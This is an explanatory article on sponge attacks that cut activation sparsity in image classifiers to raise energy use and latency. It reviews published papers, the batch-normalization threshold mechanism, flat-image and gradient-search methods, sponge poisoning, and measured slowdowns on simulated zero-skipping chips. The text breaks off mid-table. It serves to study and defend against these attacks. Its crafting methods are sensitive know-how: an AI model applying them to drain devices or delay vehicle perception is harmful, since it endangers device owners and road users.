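# Attacks that raise the energy use of neural networks by reducing activation sparsity, and the risk to edge devices and autonomous vehicles

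## Activation sparsity and attacks on efficiency

A neural network that recognises objects in a photograph mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds up the products. A large share of those numbers are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the sum, so some chips and programs skip these multiplications to save energy and time. The savings depend on the number of zeros, which depends partly on the picture. An attacker who can influence the picture, or the network itself, can therefore try to reduce the number of zeros. Each inference (one run of the finished network on one input) then uses more energy and time, while the output may stay the same.

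The idea goes back to two papers from June 2020. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) described inputs that push a network towards its worst-case use of energy and time, called sponge examples because they soak up energy. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) proposed attacks aimed specifically at reducing the number of zero activations. The journal received that manuscript on 18 April, about seven weeks before *Sponge Examples* became public on 5 June, so the two groups probably arrived at the idea separately.

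A sponge example is any input crafted to raise the energy or time that one inference takes. Sponge examples against language models work mostly by making the model process and produce more text, but a sparsity attack works only by removing zeros from the activations.

### Where the zeros come from

An image enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer is usually a convolution, which slides a small set of weights (numbers learned in training) across the grid. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. For example, a row of ten pixels might have the values 2, 3, 7, 8, 5, 1, 1, 4, 6, 2, and the weights might be −1, 0 and 1. The sum at the first position is then −1×2 + 0×3 + 1×7 = 5. Sliding the weights along one pixel at a time gives eight sums in total.

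Batch normalization then rescales each sum x. Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

bn(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

μ and v are a mean and a variance estimated during training, γ and β are a learned factor and offset, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the division stable. These values normally stay fixed after training. If μ = 1, v = 4, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, and we ignore ε, the formula halves every value. The last step is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

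| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After convolution | 5 | 5 | −2 | −7 | −4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| After batch normalization | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −3.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1 |
| After ReLU | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Weight in the next layer | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Product | 2.5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

A layer's activations are the values it computes from a given input and passes on. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero, so a layer with four zeros among its eight activations has a sparsity of 50%. Activation density is the share that are not zero.

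The next layer multiplies the eight activations by eight weights and adds the products, which gives 3. Dense execution runs all eight multiplications, including those with zeros, so the number of operations is the same for every picture. Zero-skipping hardware (the term here includes software that does the same) runs only the four at positions 1, 2, 6 and 7. It may also store the activations in a compressed form without the zeros, which reduces memory traffic. Both savings matter because the energy of an inference depends mainly on the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses.

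Now suppose a slightly altered picture leaves 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 at positions 3, 5 and 8, where there were zeros. The sum moves from 3 to 2.9, which will rarely change what the network recognises, but the zero-skipping chip now runs seven multiplications instead of four. A chip under dense execution runs eight in both cases, so the attacker gains nothing. This dependence on the hardware limits everything that follows. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that ordinary dense programs on graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zero activations.

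Zeros are as common in real networks as in the invented row. Krithivasan and colleagues found activation sparsity between 48% and 74% in the networks they used. Müller and Quiring counted only the activations directly after ReLU. On 50,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, they measured an average density of 0.592 for ResNet-18 and 0.397 for DenseNet-161.

The middle weight in the convolution above is also zero, so a chip can skip that multiplication too. Unlike activations, weights stay the same for every picture after training, so someone who can only submit pictures cannot take this saving away. Engineers create zero weights by pruning, which means removing weights that matter little to the result. Nvidia's A100 graphics processor, for example, can speed up a network in which two out of every four weights are zero.

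The number of zeros among a network's activations depends on the input, so it varies even without an attacker. Over 500 images, Krithivasan and colleagues observed that a small network's activation sparsity varied by nearly 6%, and its running time on Cnvlutin, a chip design that skips zeros, varied by nearly 10%. A sparsity attack pushes this variation toward fewer zeros, which raises energy use. The next section explains how an image can do this, given the fixed constants of batch normalization.

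### Attacks on accuracy and attacks on efficiency

Most research on attacks against neural networks concerns wrong answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of the field, and in its edition of March 2025 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks on predictive systems by the property that they violate. An integrity violation forces a system to perform badly at its intended task and to produce outputs that suit the attacker, as when someone alters a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit. An availability breakdown prevents other users or processes from getting timely and reliable access to what the system provides. Attacks on energy and computing time have their own entry under availability. (The taxonomy's third heading, privacy, concerns leaked information and plays no part here.)

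Here, an accuracy attack, also called an integrity attack, is meant to cause a wrong output. An efficiency attack is meant to increase energy use or computation time, by any mechanism. A sparsity attack is an efficiency attack that works by reducing activation sparsity.

Efficiency attacks are one kind of attack on availability. Shumailov and colleagues note that tampering with training data to make a model inaccurate may also count as an availability attack in some contexts, because the model is no longer useful, even though it may still run at its normal speed and energy use. Accuracy and efficiency attacks have different aims, but their techniques overlap a good deal. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, observe that many existing accuracy attacks can serve as efficiency attacks if the attacker optimises a different quantity, such as the number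 of zero activations instead of the label error. An efficiency attacker needs to know more about how the system runs than an accuracy attacker does, because removing zeros adds work only on hardware that would have skipped them.

Attackers can also increase the computation needed for inference in other ways. Many object detectors remove duplicate boxes in a step called non-maximum suppression, which takes longer when an attacker makes the detector propose more candidate boxes. Some networks stop early when an intermediate result is confident enough, and an input that keeps the confidence low prevents this. A language model generates text piece by piece, so an input that makes the output longer increases the computation for the request.

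These mechanisms can produce similar symptoms, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The simulated crashes that Gu and colleagues report in their survey came from attacks that overload non-maximum suppression and object tracking (the step that follows each object from frame to frame), not from lost sparsity.

### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

An attacker may tamper with the input, with the training or with the stored weights.

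Tampering with the input is easiest when a service accepts images from strangers. Shumailov and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who can submit unlimited inputs but cannot physically access or reprogram the machine. A car's camera is harder to reach. The attacker must either alter the digital image between the sensor and the network or put something in front of the lens, such as a printed patch, a sticker or a projected pattern. A survey by Gu and colleagues includes a table that matches attacks to their means of delivery. The physical attacks in it all concern non-maximum suppression and tracking, while those on activation sparsity use digitally altered inputs, tampered training or tampered weights. On that survey's evidence, reducing activation sparsity with an object placed in the street is still a conjecture.

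An altered picture raises the cost of one inference. To drain a battery or slow a system for any length of time, the attacker has to repeat the attack on many pictures without anybody noticing, which is why Krithivasan and colleagues require that the change to each picture be small and the label stay the same. (It need not be the right label. If the network was wrong about the original picture, it should be wrong about the altered one in the same way.)

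An attacker who tampers with training avoids this repetition. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, which makes the trained model produce fewer zeros on ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not need to touch the camera. The attack is possible when a model's owner pays an untrustworthy third party to train it. It is also possible in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a server that combines them into one model; Cinà and colleagues show that controlling a few updates is enough. An attacker can also change a model after training by editing its stored parameters or flipping bits in memory. This has the same lasting effect but requires access to the file or the device.

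How well an attacker can use this access depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal values, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the number of zero activations. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe what comes back. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

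A black-box attacker trying to reduce sparsity can't judge progress from the model's labels or confidence scores, as an attacker trying to cause a wrong label can, because these outputs don't show how many activations are zero. The attacker needs to measure response time or energy use instead. Shumailov and colleagues allow their black-box adversary to do either, with the energy measured from a distance. Krithivasan and colleagues assume a more restricted adversary, who sees the labels and confidence scores but has no way of finding out the sparsity.

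An attacker who has no measurements of the target has to rely on transfer, which means crafting the input on a different model whose internals are visible and hoping that it has the same effect on the target. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Müller and Quiring trace the loss of zero activations to an interaction between convolution, batch normalization and ReLU that many image classifiers share.

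Efficiency attacks are usually harder to carry out than the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues suggests. The taxonomy describes them as requiring only black-box access, which is true of some. The table in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues covers 19 papers on inference-time attacks, across all mechanisms. The attackers had white-box access in 16 of them, and the table marks only six of those attacks as transferable to models the attacker cannot inspect. The taxonomy says that white-box tests are meant to show what a worst-case adversary could do, and most figures on efficiency attacks are best read as worst cases.

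### Why the examples are cars and battery-powered devices

An edge device, such as a phone, a wearable sensor, a drone or the computer in a car, runs the network itself instead of sending the data to a data centre. Edge devices have the most to gain from skipping zeros because their power is limited by a battery or a tight power budget, which also leaves less room for an inference that uses more energy than planned. An efficiency attack on a data centre may lead to a higher electricity bill or a slower service, while an attack on a sensor in a field makes it run out of charge earlier.

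When a chip produces more heat than its cooling can remove, it slows itself down, which is called thermal throttling. Using more energy can therefore make a computation take longer even if the number of operations has hardly changed. Heat also wears out components. Shumailov and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a rise of 15 °C doubles the failure rate of components.

In a vehicle, inference must also meet deadlines. Krithivasan and colleagues say a self-driving car should detect an obstacle or an unforeseen change in its surroundings within around 600 milliseconds. A slower inference does harm only once it has used up the slack, which is the time left between the end of a computation and its deadline. There may be little slack if the designers counted on the average number of zeros. They could instead plan for a picture with hardly any zeros, but Krithivasan and colleagues object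 that this would essentially give up the benefit of skipping them. That seems too strong, since a chip built for the worst case would still use less energy on ordinary pictures, though the designers would lose the chance to fit a smaller and cheaper one. Both papers of June 2020 use the self-driving car to explain why the threat matters, but neither group tested a driving system. Their experiments used image classifiers and, in the case of Shumailov and colleagues, language models.

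## How an input reduces the number of zeros

Batch normalization constants stay fixed after training, so an attacker who controls only the picture has to find one that produces few zeros with those constants. Müller and Quiring started from pictures that already produced few zeros. Some were sponge examples from earlier attack methods, and the others were the photographs with the highest activation density in the ImageNet validation set, a collection of 50,000 test pictures. All had large areas of uniform colour.

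Across 1,000 random photographs and 200 sponge examples, flatter pictures produced higher activation densities in ResNet-18. This may be surprising, because a flat picture contains little for a network to detect. Flatness was measured by the standard deviation of the pixel values within a small window, averaged over every position in the picture.

### Flat pictures and the zero threshold

A real layer applies many small sets of weights, or filters, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. The filter in the earlier example, with weights −1, 0 and 1, subtracts each pixel from the one two places to its right. The result is large where the brightness changes and close to zero where it doesn't. Müller and Quiring argue that this holds generally: a filter encodes a pattern, so a picture without patterns gets a weak response. (This is exact only for filters whose weights add up to zero. Other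 filters also respond to brightness, and a flat picture then gives values that lie close together but not necessarily near zero.)

Only values that are above zero after batch normalization survive ReLU. In Müller and Quiring's notation, where σ is the variance that the earlier formula called v, the output of batch normalization is zero when

γ · (x − μ) / √(σ + ε) + β = 0

Moving β to the other side, multiplying by √(σ + ε) / γ and adding μ gives the value of x at which this happens, the zero threshold:

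θ = μ − β · √(σ + ε) / γ

If γ is positive, every value above θ is nonzero after ReLU and every other value becomes zero. Müller and Quiring give this rule without mentioning that γ must be positive. With a negative γ, the values below θ would be nonzero instead.

The channel in the earlier example had μ = 1, σ = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5, so its threshold was 0. If training had produced β = 1 instead, the threshold would be 1 − 1×2/1 = −1, and batch normalization would turn each x into (x + 1)/2. The table shows what this channel does with the patterned row of pixels from before and with a nearly flat row with the values 5, 5, 5.2, 5.1, 5, 4.9, 5, 5.1, 5 and 5.

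| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned row, after convolution | 5 | 5 | −2 | −7 | −4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| After batch normalization | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| After ReLU | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Flat row, after convolution | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| After batch normalization | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
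| After ReLU | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The patterned row has a density of 50% and the flat row 100%. The flat row's values are so close together that a small upward shift makes all of them positive. The same shift is too small to make any of the patterned row's negative values positive.

A downward shift would have the opposite effect. With β = 0 the threshold is 1, and the flat row produces only zeros, while the patterned row keeps its four non-zero values. A flat picture therefore makes the values in each channel nearly all zero or nearly all non-zero, and it raises the density of the whole layer only if enough channels have negative thresholds.

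The thresholds depend only on the trained constants, so Müller and Quiring could calculate them without any input images. They did this for the first ten places in each network where ReLU follows batch normalization. They found that in common networks such as ResNet the thresholds are more often negative than positive, but they don't explain why training has this result. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) describes a consistent earlier finding that simpler, fully connected networks tended to have less sparse activations when trained with batch normalization than without it.

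The effect repeats in later layers because convolution and pooling (which condenses neighbouring values into one) mostly keep a narrow range of values narrow. ResNets also have shortcuts that add the output of an earlier ReLU to the values in a later layer. The added values are nearly always zero or positive, so the shortcuts can rarely lower the density.

### Tests of the explanation

Flat pictures might share some other property that causes the high density. Müller and Quiring therefore checked the intermediate steps on ResNet-18, again at the first ten places where ReLU follows batch normalization. They compared 100 sponge examples with the 100 photographs that had the lowest density and with 100 images of random noise. Before batch normalization, the values from the sponge examples varied less within each channel and had averages closer to zero. Batch normalization also increased the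 density of these values more. All three results are consistent with the explanation. They show these results only for ResNet-18 but report the same effect on the other networks.

They also varied flatness directly by drawing every pixel at random from a normal distribution with a fixed, medium mean brightness and changing only the standard deviation. A small standard deviation, which makes the image flatter, gave the highest density on all the networks they tested. This is better evidence than the comparison of photographs, which differ in more than flatness.

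Random noise over the full range of pixel values is the opposite of a flat picture, so it should produce more zeros than a photograph. It clearly does on ResNet-18, where the density is 0.495 for noise and 0.592 for photographs. The difference is small on two of the DenseNets, and on DenseNet-201 noise gives a slightly higher density than photographs do.

### Densities on seven image classifiers

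Müller and Quiring used this explanation to develop two ways of finding sponge examples. The first is to generate flat images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 2/255, which is barely visible. Without this variation, the attacker would have to send the same image repeatedly, which is easy to detect. The second is to measure the activation density that many ordinary photographs produce and keep the photographs with the highest density.

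They tested both on seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 100 images per method, and compared them with their own reimplementations of the genetic algorithm and the gradient-based search of Shumailov and colleagues. The table gives the average density after ReLU and, for the older methods, includes only the better result of the two.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Older methods (better of two) | 100 densest photographs | Flat images |
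|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Flat images raised the density on every network. They raised it more than the older methods did on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, but slightly less on ResNet-101 and the three DenseNets. This comparison is only approximate, because Müller and Quiring's version of the genetic algorithm reached densities on average 0.038 higher than the published ones. That difference is about half of the average gain the algorithm achieved in their own tests, though they call it small.

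The larger advantage of flat images and dense photographs is speed. The older methods took between 23 and 136 minutes to produce a single sponge example, depending on the network. Generating a flat image took 0.00 minutes when rounded to two decimal places, and selecting dense photographs took at most about eight seconds per photograph kept. Flat images are therefore much more practical for an attacker who wants to send thousands of different pictures.

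*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from a later test, which used Müller and Quiring's code on networks trained on two other image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. On ResNet-18, flat images raised the density from 0.588 to 0.643 with CIFAR-10 and from 0.592 to 0.675 with Tiny ImageNet. On MobileNetV2, they raised it from 0.628 to 0.656 with Tiny ImageNet, but it fell slightly with CIFAR-10, from 0.646 to 0.640. The attack can therefore fail on a network with both batch normalization and ReLU, as one would expect if its success depends on the thresholds that a particular training run produces.

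Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that flat images are also easy to recognise because their pixel values have an unusual distribution. Flat images show nothing, so an attacker who replaced a car's camera image with one would blind the car, and the extra energy would hardly matter. They are more useful against a service that accepts pictures from anyone, where the attacker doesn't care about the answer. The dense photographs are less effective but look like any other photograph.

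### Transfer to networks the attacker cannot inspect

Müller and Quiring tested transfer between pairs of their seven networks. Images crafted on one network also raised the density on others above those networks' averages for ordinary photographs. This is unsurprising for flat images, because only their brightness can be adjusted for each network, and brightness made very little difference.

A photograph might be dense on one network because of something peculiar to that network. Müller and Quiring measured the density of every ImageNet validation photograph on all seven networks and calculated Kendall's τ, a measure of how far two rankings agree, for each pair of networks. For two photographs picked at random, τ is the probability that both networks agree on which is denser, minus the probability that they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was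 0.636, so two networks agreed on about 82% of pairs of photographs on average (ignoring ties).

An attacker can therefore run photographs through a freely available network, keep those that produce the fewest zeros, and expect most of them to produce few zeros on the target too. But all seven networks use ReLU after batch normalization and were trained on the same image dataset. The result is weak evidence about networks without batch normalization or with activation functions that produce few zeros.

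### The most that an attack can add

Müller and Quiring counted activations and did not measure joules or seconds. To get from density to energy, one needs an assumption about how the hardware's work depends on the number of non-zero activations. The simplest is that work is proportional to density. If W is the work at density d and W′ the work at the higher density d′, then

W′ / W = d′ / d ≤ 1 / d

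An attack can at most remove the saving from skipping zeros, because density cannot exceed 1. At that density, the chip has no zeros left to skip and does as much work as it would under dense execution.

For ResNet-18, flat images multiply the work by 0.710/0.592, or 1.20. The ceiling, with no zeros at all, is 1/0.592, or 1.69. Across the seven networks, flat images multiply the work by 1.10 to 1.20, while the ceilings range from 1.61 for MobileNetV2 to 2.52 for DenseNet-161. The ceiling is highest for the networks that normally have the most zeros, because they save the most work by skipping zeros. Even the highest ceiling is far below the more than twentyfold increase in energy that the attacks on language models by Shumailov and colleagues can cause.

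The assumption of proportional work leaves out several factors, most of which make the real increase smaller. Part of a chip's energy use does not depend on the number of zeros, because the circuits draw some power even when idle and the chip has to load the weights. If half the energy is fixed, a 20% increase in the rest raises the total by only 10%. Some of the new non-zero activations will also be paired with zero weights, so a chip that skips both kinds of zero still avoids those multiplications. Running time is harder to predict than energy use. Gu and colleagues warn that it may depend on memory transfers or on the overhead of starting each computation, so more work need not take proportionally longer.

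The number of added multiplications also depends on which zeros the input removes. Suppose a network has two layers with 1,000 activations each, half of them zero. Each activation in layer A goes into 100 multiplications, and each in layer B into 1,000, so hardware that skips zeros performs 50,000 + 500,000 = 550,000 multiplications. Replacing 100 zeros with other values in either layer raises the network's density from 0.50 to 0.55, a ratio of 1.10. In layer A this adds 10,000 multiplications, or 1.8%, while in layer B it adds 100,000, or 18%.

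*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) studies spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses only when active. It measures activity by multiplying the number of pulses from each neuron by the number of connections that neuron feeds. Müller and Quiring's average density does not weight neurons by their connections.

The measured increase in density can depend heavily on which values are counted. In ResNet-18, the gradient-based sponge examples of Shumailov and colleagues raised the density after ReLU from 0.596 to 0.685, an increase of 15%, but the energy estimated by simulation rose by only 3%. The density across the entire network also rose by 3%, from 0.869 to 0.896. This measure includes values that do not come directly from a ReLU and are rarely zero. It can increase by a factor of at most 1/0.869, or 1.15, in ResNet-18. The figure of 1.69 therefore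 applies only to hardware whose work depends on the activations after ReLU alone.

### Why attacks stay below the ceiling

To reach the ceiling, an attacker would need a single picture that leaves no zeros anywhere, and for some networks no such picture exists. Shumailov and colleagues calculated which values stay at zero for every possible picture by tracking the range each value can take as the pixels vary from black to white. This gives a maximum density across the entire network of 0.981 for ResNet-18 and 0.811 for DenseNet-161. The true maximums are probably lower, because the calculation counts every value that some picture could make non-zero, and there may be no single picture that makes them all non-zero at once.

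One of the two reasons Müller and Quiring give for their own attack falling short is that different filters respond to different patterns, and a picture can't match all of them. For example, whenever the filter −1, 0, 1 gives 5, its mirror image 1, 0, −1 gives −5. If both channels have a threshold of 0, no picture can make both non-zero at the same position. If both have a threshold of −1, both are non-zero only when the sum lies between −1 and 1, which requires a nearly flat picture. If both have a threshold of 1, a flat picture leaves zeros in both, and a patterned one can make only one of them non-zero at any position. No picture is best for all of these channels, and a flat one does well because negative thresholds are more common.

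The other reason is that the input has less influence on the distribution of values with each successive layer. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found that more of the effect on density occurred in the first few layers. An attacker can shape the values in the first layer quite precisely, but has less and less control as later layers mix and rescale them.

Müller and Quiring acknowledge that flat pictures may not be the best possible attack. They suggest that future attacks will have to control the activations more precisely instead of just making them as large as possible. Making a non-zero activation larger does not remove another zero, so a search that rewards size uses part of its computation on changes that do not increase the chip's energy use.

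### Ordinary scenes with flat surfaces

Some unaltered photographs are fairly flat. Müller and Quiring mention pictures taken under water or with sky in the background. The 100 densest photographs in their test had a density of 0.680 on ResNet-18, which means 15% more work than for an average photograph if work is proportional to density. They make up only 0.2% of the collection, but a camera that points at the same kind of scene all day might record many such pictures in a row. A device whose battery or cooling is barely sufficient for average pictures could then run out of power or overheat without an attack.

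Müller and Quiring also tried to reverse the effect by training a finished ResNet-18 further on 2,510 flat photographs from ImageNet. Its activation sparsity on 216 other flat photographs rose by 4.5% on average, and the negative thresholds moved slightly upwards. The same amount of training on randomly chosen photographs did not increase sparsity. This supports the idea that the thresholds matter, though the experiment covers only one network and a few hundred test photographs.

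It is less certain that open sky raises the density. Müller and Quiring infer this from the general trend and did not measure sky scenes separately. When Shumailov and colleagues compared ImageNet categories on ResNet-18, "wing" was among those with the most zeros and "greenhouse" among those with the fewest. The wings are those of aircraft, often photographed against the sky, while greenhouses tend to be full of plants and window frames. If flat backgrounds were decisive, one would expect the opposite order. The trend may still hold across individual photographs, since category averages can hide a lot of variation, but it is not reliable enough to predict the energy use of a particular kind of scene. For a camera in a car, one would have to measure the density on actual driving footage.

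## Attacks through the input, tested on simulated chips

To make a network use more energy on a particular picture, an attacker has to alter that picture, preferably without changing the label the network gives it. Flat images have no content, and dense photographs taken from a collection may not show what the attacker wants. Krithivasan and colleagues developed a way to make such alterations and estimated their effect with software models of two processors that skip zeros.

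### A search that counts non-zero activations

With white-box access, the attacker searches for an altered picture x that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(x) = L_sparsity(x) + c · L_label(x)

L_sparsity falls as more activations become non-zero. L_label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the label it gave the original picture, so it falls as that probability rises. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

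L_sparsity cannot simply be the number of zeros. That number changes in jumps, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves it the same, and the search gets no hint of which way to move. Krithivasan and colleagues replace it with a smooth estimate:

L_sparsity(x) = −(1/k) · Σ tanh(β · a)

The sum runs over all activations a in the network, and k is the number of neurons. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches 1 for large positive values, at a rate set by β. With β = 5, an activation of 0 adds nothing to the sum, 0.1 adds 0.46, 0.5 adds 0.99 and 3 adds 1.00. The sum is therefore roughly the number of non-zero activations, and a larger β brings it closer to the exact number. Since a zero saves more work in some layers than in others, a refined version multiplies each layer's part of the sum by that layer's share of the running time or energy on the target chip.

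The search starts from the original picture and repeatedly changes the pixels slightly to lower L. After each step, it pulls the picture back if a pixel has left the valid range or if the L2 distance from the original (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) exceeds a limit. If the label has changed after the last step, the method raises c and starts again; otherwise it can lower c to remove more zeros. In practice, one round with c = 0.5 was enough, and further rounds lowered the sparsity by only another 2–3%.

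The attack reduced sparsity almost as much when the search also aimed to keep the label unchanged. On a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the search with c = 0 divided the sparsity by 1.85, but classification accuracy fell by 70%. With c = 0.3, it divided the sparsity by 1.83 and accuracy did not fall. A possible reason is that the attack shifts negative values upwards but keeps them small, as seen in a plot of the values entering the first ReLU of another network. Multiplying by 0.1 takes a chip as much work as multiplying by 10, but the effect on the next layer's sums is a hundred times smaller.

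### Slowdowns on two simulated processors

Krithivasan and colleagues attacked four image classifiers: one for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet. They wrote a simulator of Cnvlutin from its published description and report that it closely matched the published running times and energy use. For SparCE, a general-purpose processor with added instructions for skipping zeros, they used a simulator supplied by its designers.

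One version of the attack limited the total change to an amount that a person should not notice. The other allowed any valid pixel values as long as the label stayed the same, on the grounds that nobody inspects the input of a system such as a self-driving car. This assumption favours the attacker, because an automatic check can recognise a heavily altered picture more easily than a slightly altered one.

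The table gives averages over the four networks where the paper reports them, with the range in brackets. The energy-delay product is the energy used multiplied by the time taken.

| Processor and attack | Sparsity divided by | Time multiplied by | Energy-delay product multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cnvlutin, small changes | 1.25 (1.16–1.52) | 1.19 (1.12–1.43) | 1.32 (1.18–1.67) |
| Cnvlutin, unlimited changes | 1.70 (1.55–1.82) | 1.48 (1.37–1.59) | 1.79 (1.51–1.99) |
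| SparCE, white-box attack | not given | (1.04–1.14) | (1.08–1.30) |

The paper's abstract gives a single range for the slowdown on Cnvlutin, 1.12 to 1.59, from the weakest result with small changes to the strongest with unlimited changes. The better figure for an attacker who has to stay unnoticed is 1.19.

The energy-delay product multiplies energy by running time, so it overstates the extra drain on a battery. Dividing its increase by the slowdown gives the increase in energy alone, which is about 1.11 times (1.32/1.19) for small changes to the input and 1.21 times (1.79/1.48) for unlimited ones. These figures are approximate because they divide one average by another. The attack raised energy use by about half as much as running time, probably because much of a chip's energy use does not depend on the number of zeros.

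SparCE slowed down much less. It is a general-purpose processor, so it also spends time on loop counters and on working out memory addresses, whether or not an activation is zero. Skipping zeros therefore speeds it up less, and it slows down less when there are fewer zeros to skip.

The lowest activation sparsity among the altered pictures was also 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest among the ordinary test pictures. A designer who had planned for the ordinary picture that produced the least sparsity would still have underestimated the worst case.

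### Checking the slowdown against the lost zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues also give an example for VGG16, a widely used image classifier, on Cnvlutin. Its sparsity is normally 45–50%. The attack divides this by 1.79 and multiplies the running time by nearly 1.4. These figures may seem not to fit together, but one measures zeros and the other depends on what is left over. Starting from the middle of the range:

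- sparsity falls from 0.475 to 0.475/1.79 = 0.265
- density rises from 1 − 0.475 = 0.525 to 1 − 0.265 = 0.735
- work rises by a factor of 0.735/0.525 = 1.40

If sparsity starts at 45% or 50% instead, density rises by a factor of 1.36 or 1.44. The reported slowdown is therefore what one would expect if running time on Cnvlutin is proportional to density. The 1.79-fold drop in sparsity is outside the range for small changes to the input, so the example must assume unlimited changes.

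The same calculation overestimates the slowdown for networks with more zeros. The sparsest network tested had a sparsity of 74%. Dividing this by 1.55, the smallest factor reported for unlimited changes, would double the density from 0.26 to 0.52, yet no network slowed down by more than a factor of 1.59. The first layer is probably part of the reason. It works directly on the pixels, and pictures in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain almost no zeros for an attack to remove. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the first layer takes 26% of the running time. If an attack made all the other layers take 1.5 times as long, the whole network would take 0.26 + 0.74 × 1.5 = 1.37 times as long.

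### Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect

Krithivasan and colleagues tested whether the attack transfers between networks by altering pictures using one CIFAR-10 network and submitting them to three others with different architectures. The reduction in sparsity was only 10–12% smaller than in direct attacks on each network. But the altered pictures no longer kept their labels, and accuracy fell by nearly 60%, which anyone checking the answers would have noticed.

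The black-box version of the attack has two stages. The attacker first alters a picture to reduce the number of zeros in a known network's activations, without trying to preserve the label. If the unknown network then labels the altered picture differently from the original, the attacker uses ZOO, an existing black-box attack on accuracy, to change the picture further until the original label returns. ZOO estimates the necessary changes by submitting many slightly different versions and comparing the confidence scores. Restoring the label changed the sparsity by no more than 2%. With no limit on changes to the pictures, the two-stage attack slowed the simulated Cnvlutin by factors of 1.24 to 1.50, compared with 1.37 to 1.59 for the white-box attack.

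Repeated queries make the black-box attack slow. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, it took 4.2 minutes per picture on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) for the white-box attack. Both are far too slow to alter the frames of a live video as they arrive. An attacker could prepare pictures in advance for a service that accepts uploads, but not for a moving car, because the frames its camera will record aren't known beforehand.

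### Sponge examples for image classifiers

Shumailov and colleagues used two methods to craft images, which did not have to resemble photographs or keep a label. One is a genetic algorithm that starts with a pool of random images. It repeatedly picks two of them, combines their pixels according to a random mask, changes some pixels at random and keeps the 10% of images that take the most energy or time to process. A white-box attacker estimates energy use from the number of operations, while a black-box attacker measures time or energy.

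Their other method, L-BFGS, follows the gradient and needs white-box access. It maximises the sum of the sizes of all the layers' activations, where a layer's size is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. A larger size doesn't always mean more non-zero activations. A layer with activations 3 and 0 has size 3, while a layer with activations 1 and 1 has size 1.41, so the layer with a zero scores higher. The tanh sum with β = 5 is about 1 for the first layer and about 2 for the second, so it gives the higher score to the layer with more non-zero activations, as an attacker wants.

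To estimate energy use, Shumailov and colleagues wrote a simulator that counts multiplications and accesses to main memory. It assigns 3.7 picojoules to each multiplication and 1,950 to each fetch of a 32-bit value from memory, based on published measurements for an older generation of chips. It makes one estimate for a chip that skips multiplications by zero and compresses its memory traffic, and another for a chip that does neither. The energy ratio is the first estimate divided by the second. A ratio of 0.87 means these two features save 13% of the energy, and a ratio of 1 means they save nothing.

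The table compares ordinary ImageNet photographs with images made by the better of the two crafting methods, which was L-BFGS for every network except DenseNet-201. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Network | Energy ratio, photographs | Energy ratio, sponge examples | Increase in energy | Share of the saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.871 | 0.899 | 3.1% | 22% |
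| ResNet-50 | 0.842 | 0.863 | 2.6% | 13% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.839 | 0.857 | 2.2% | 11% |
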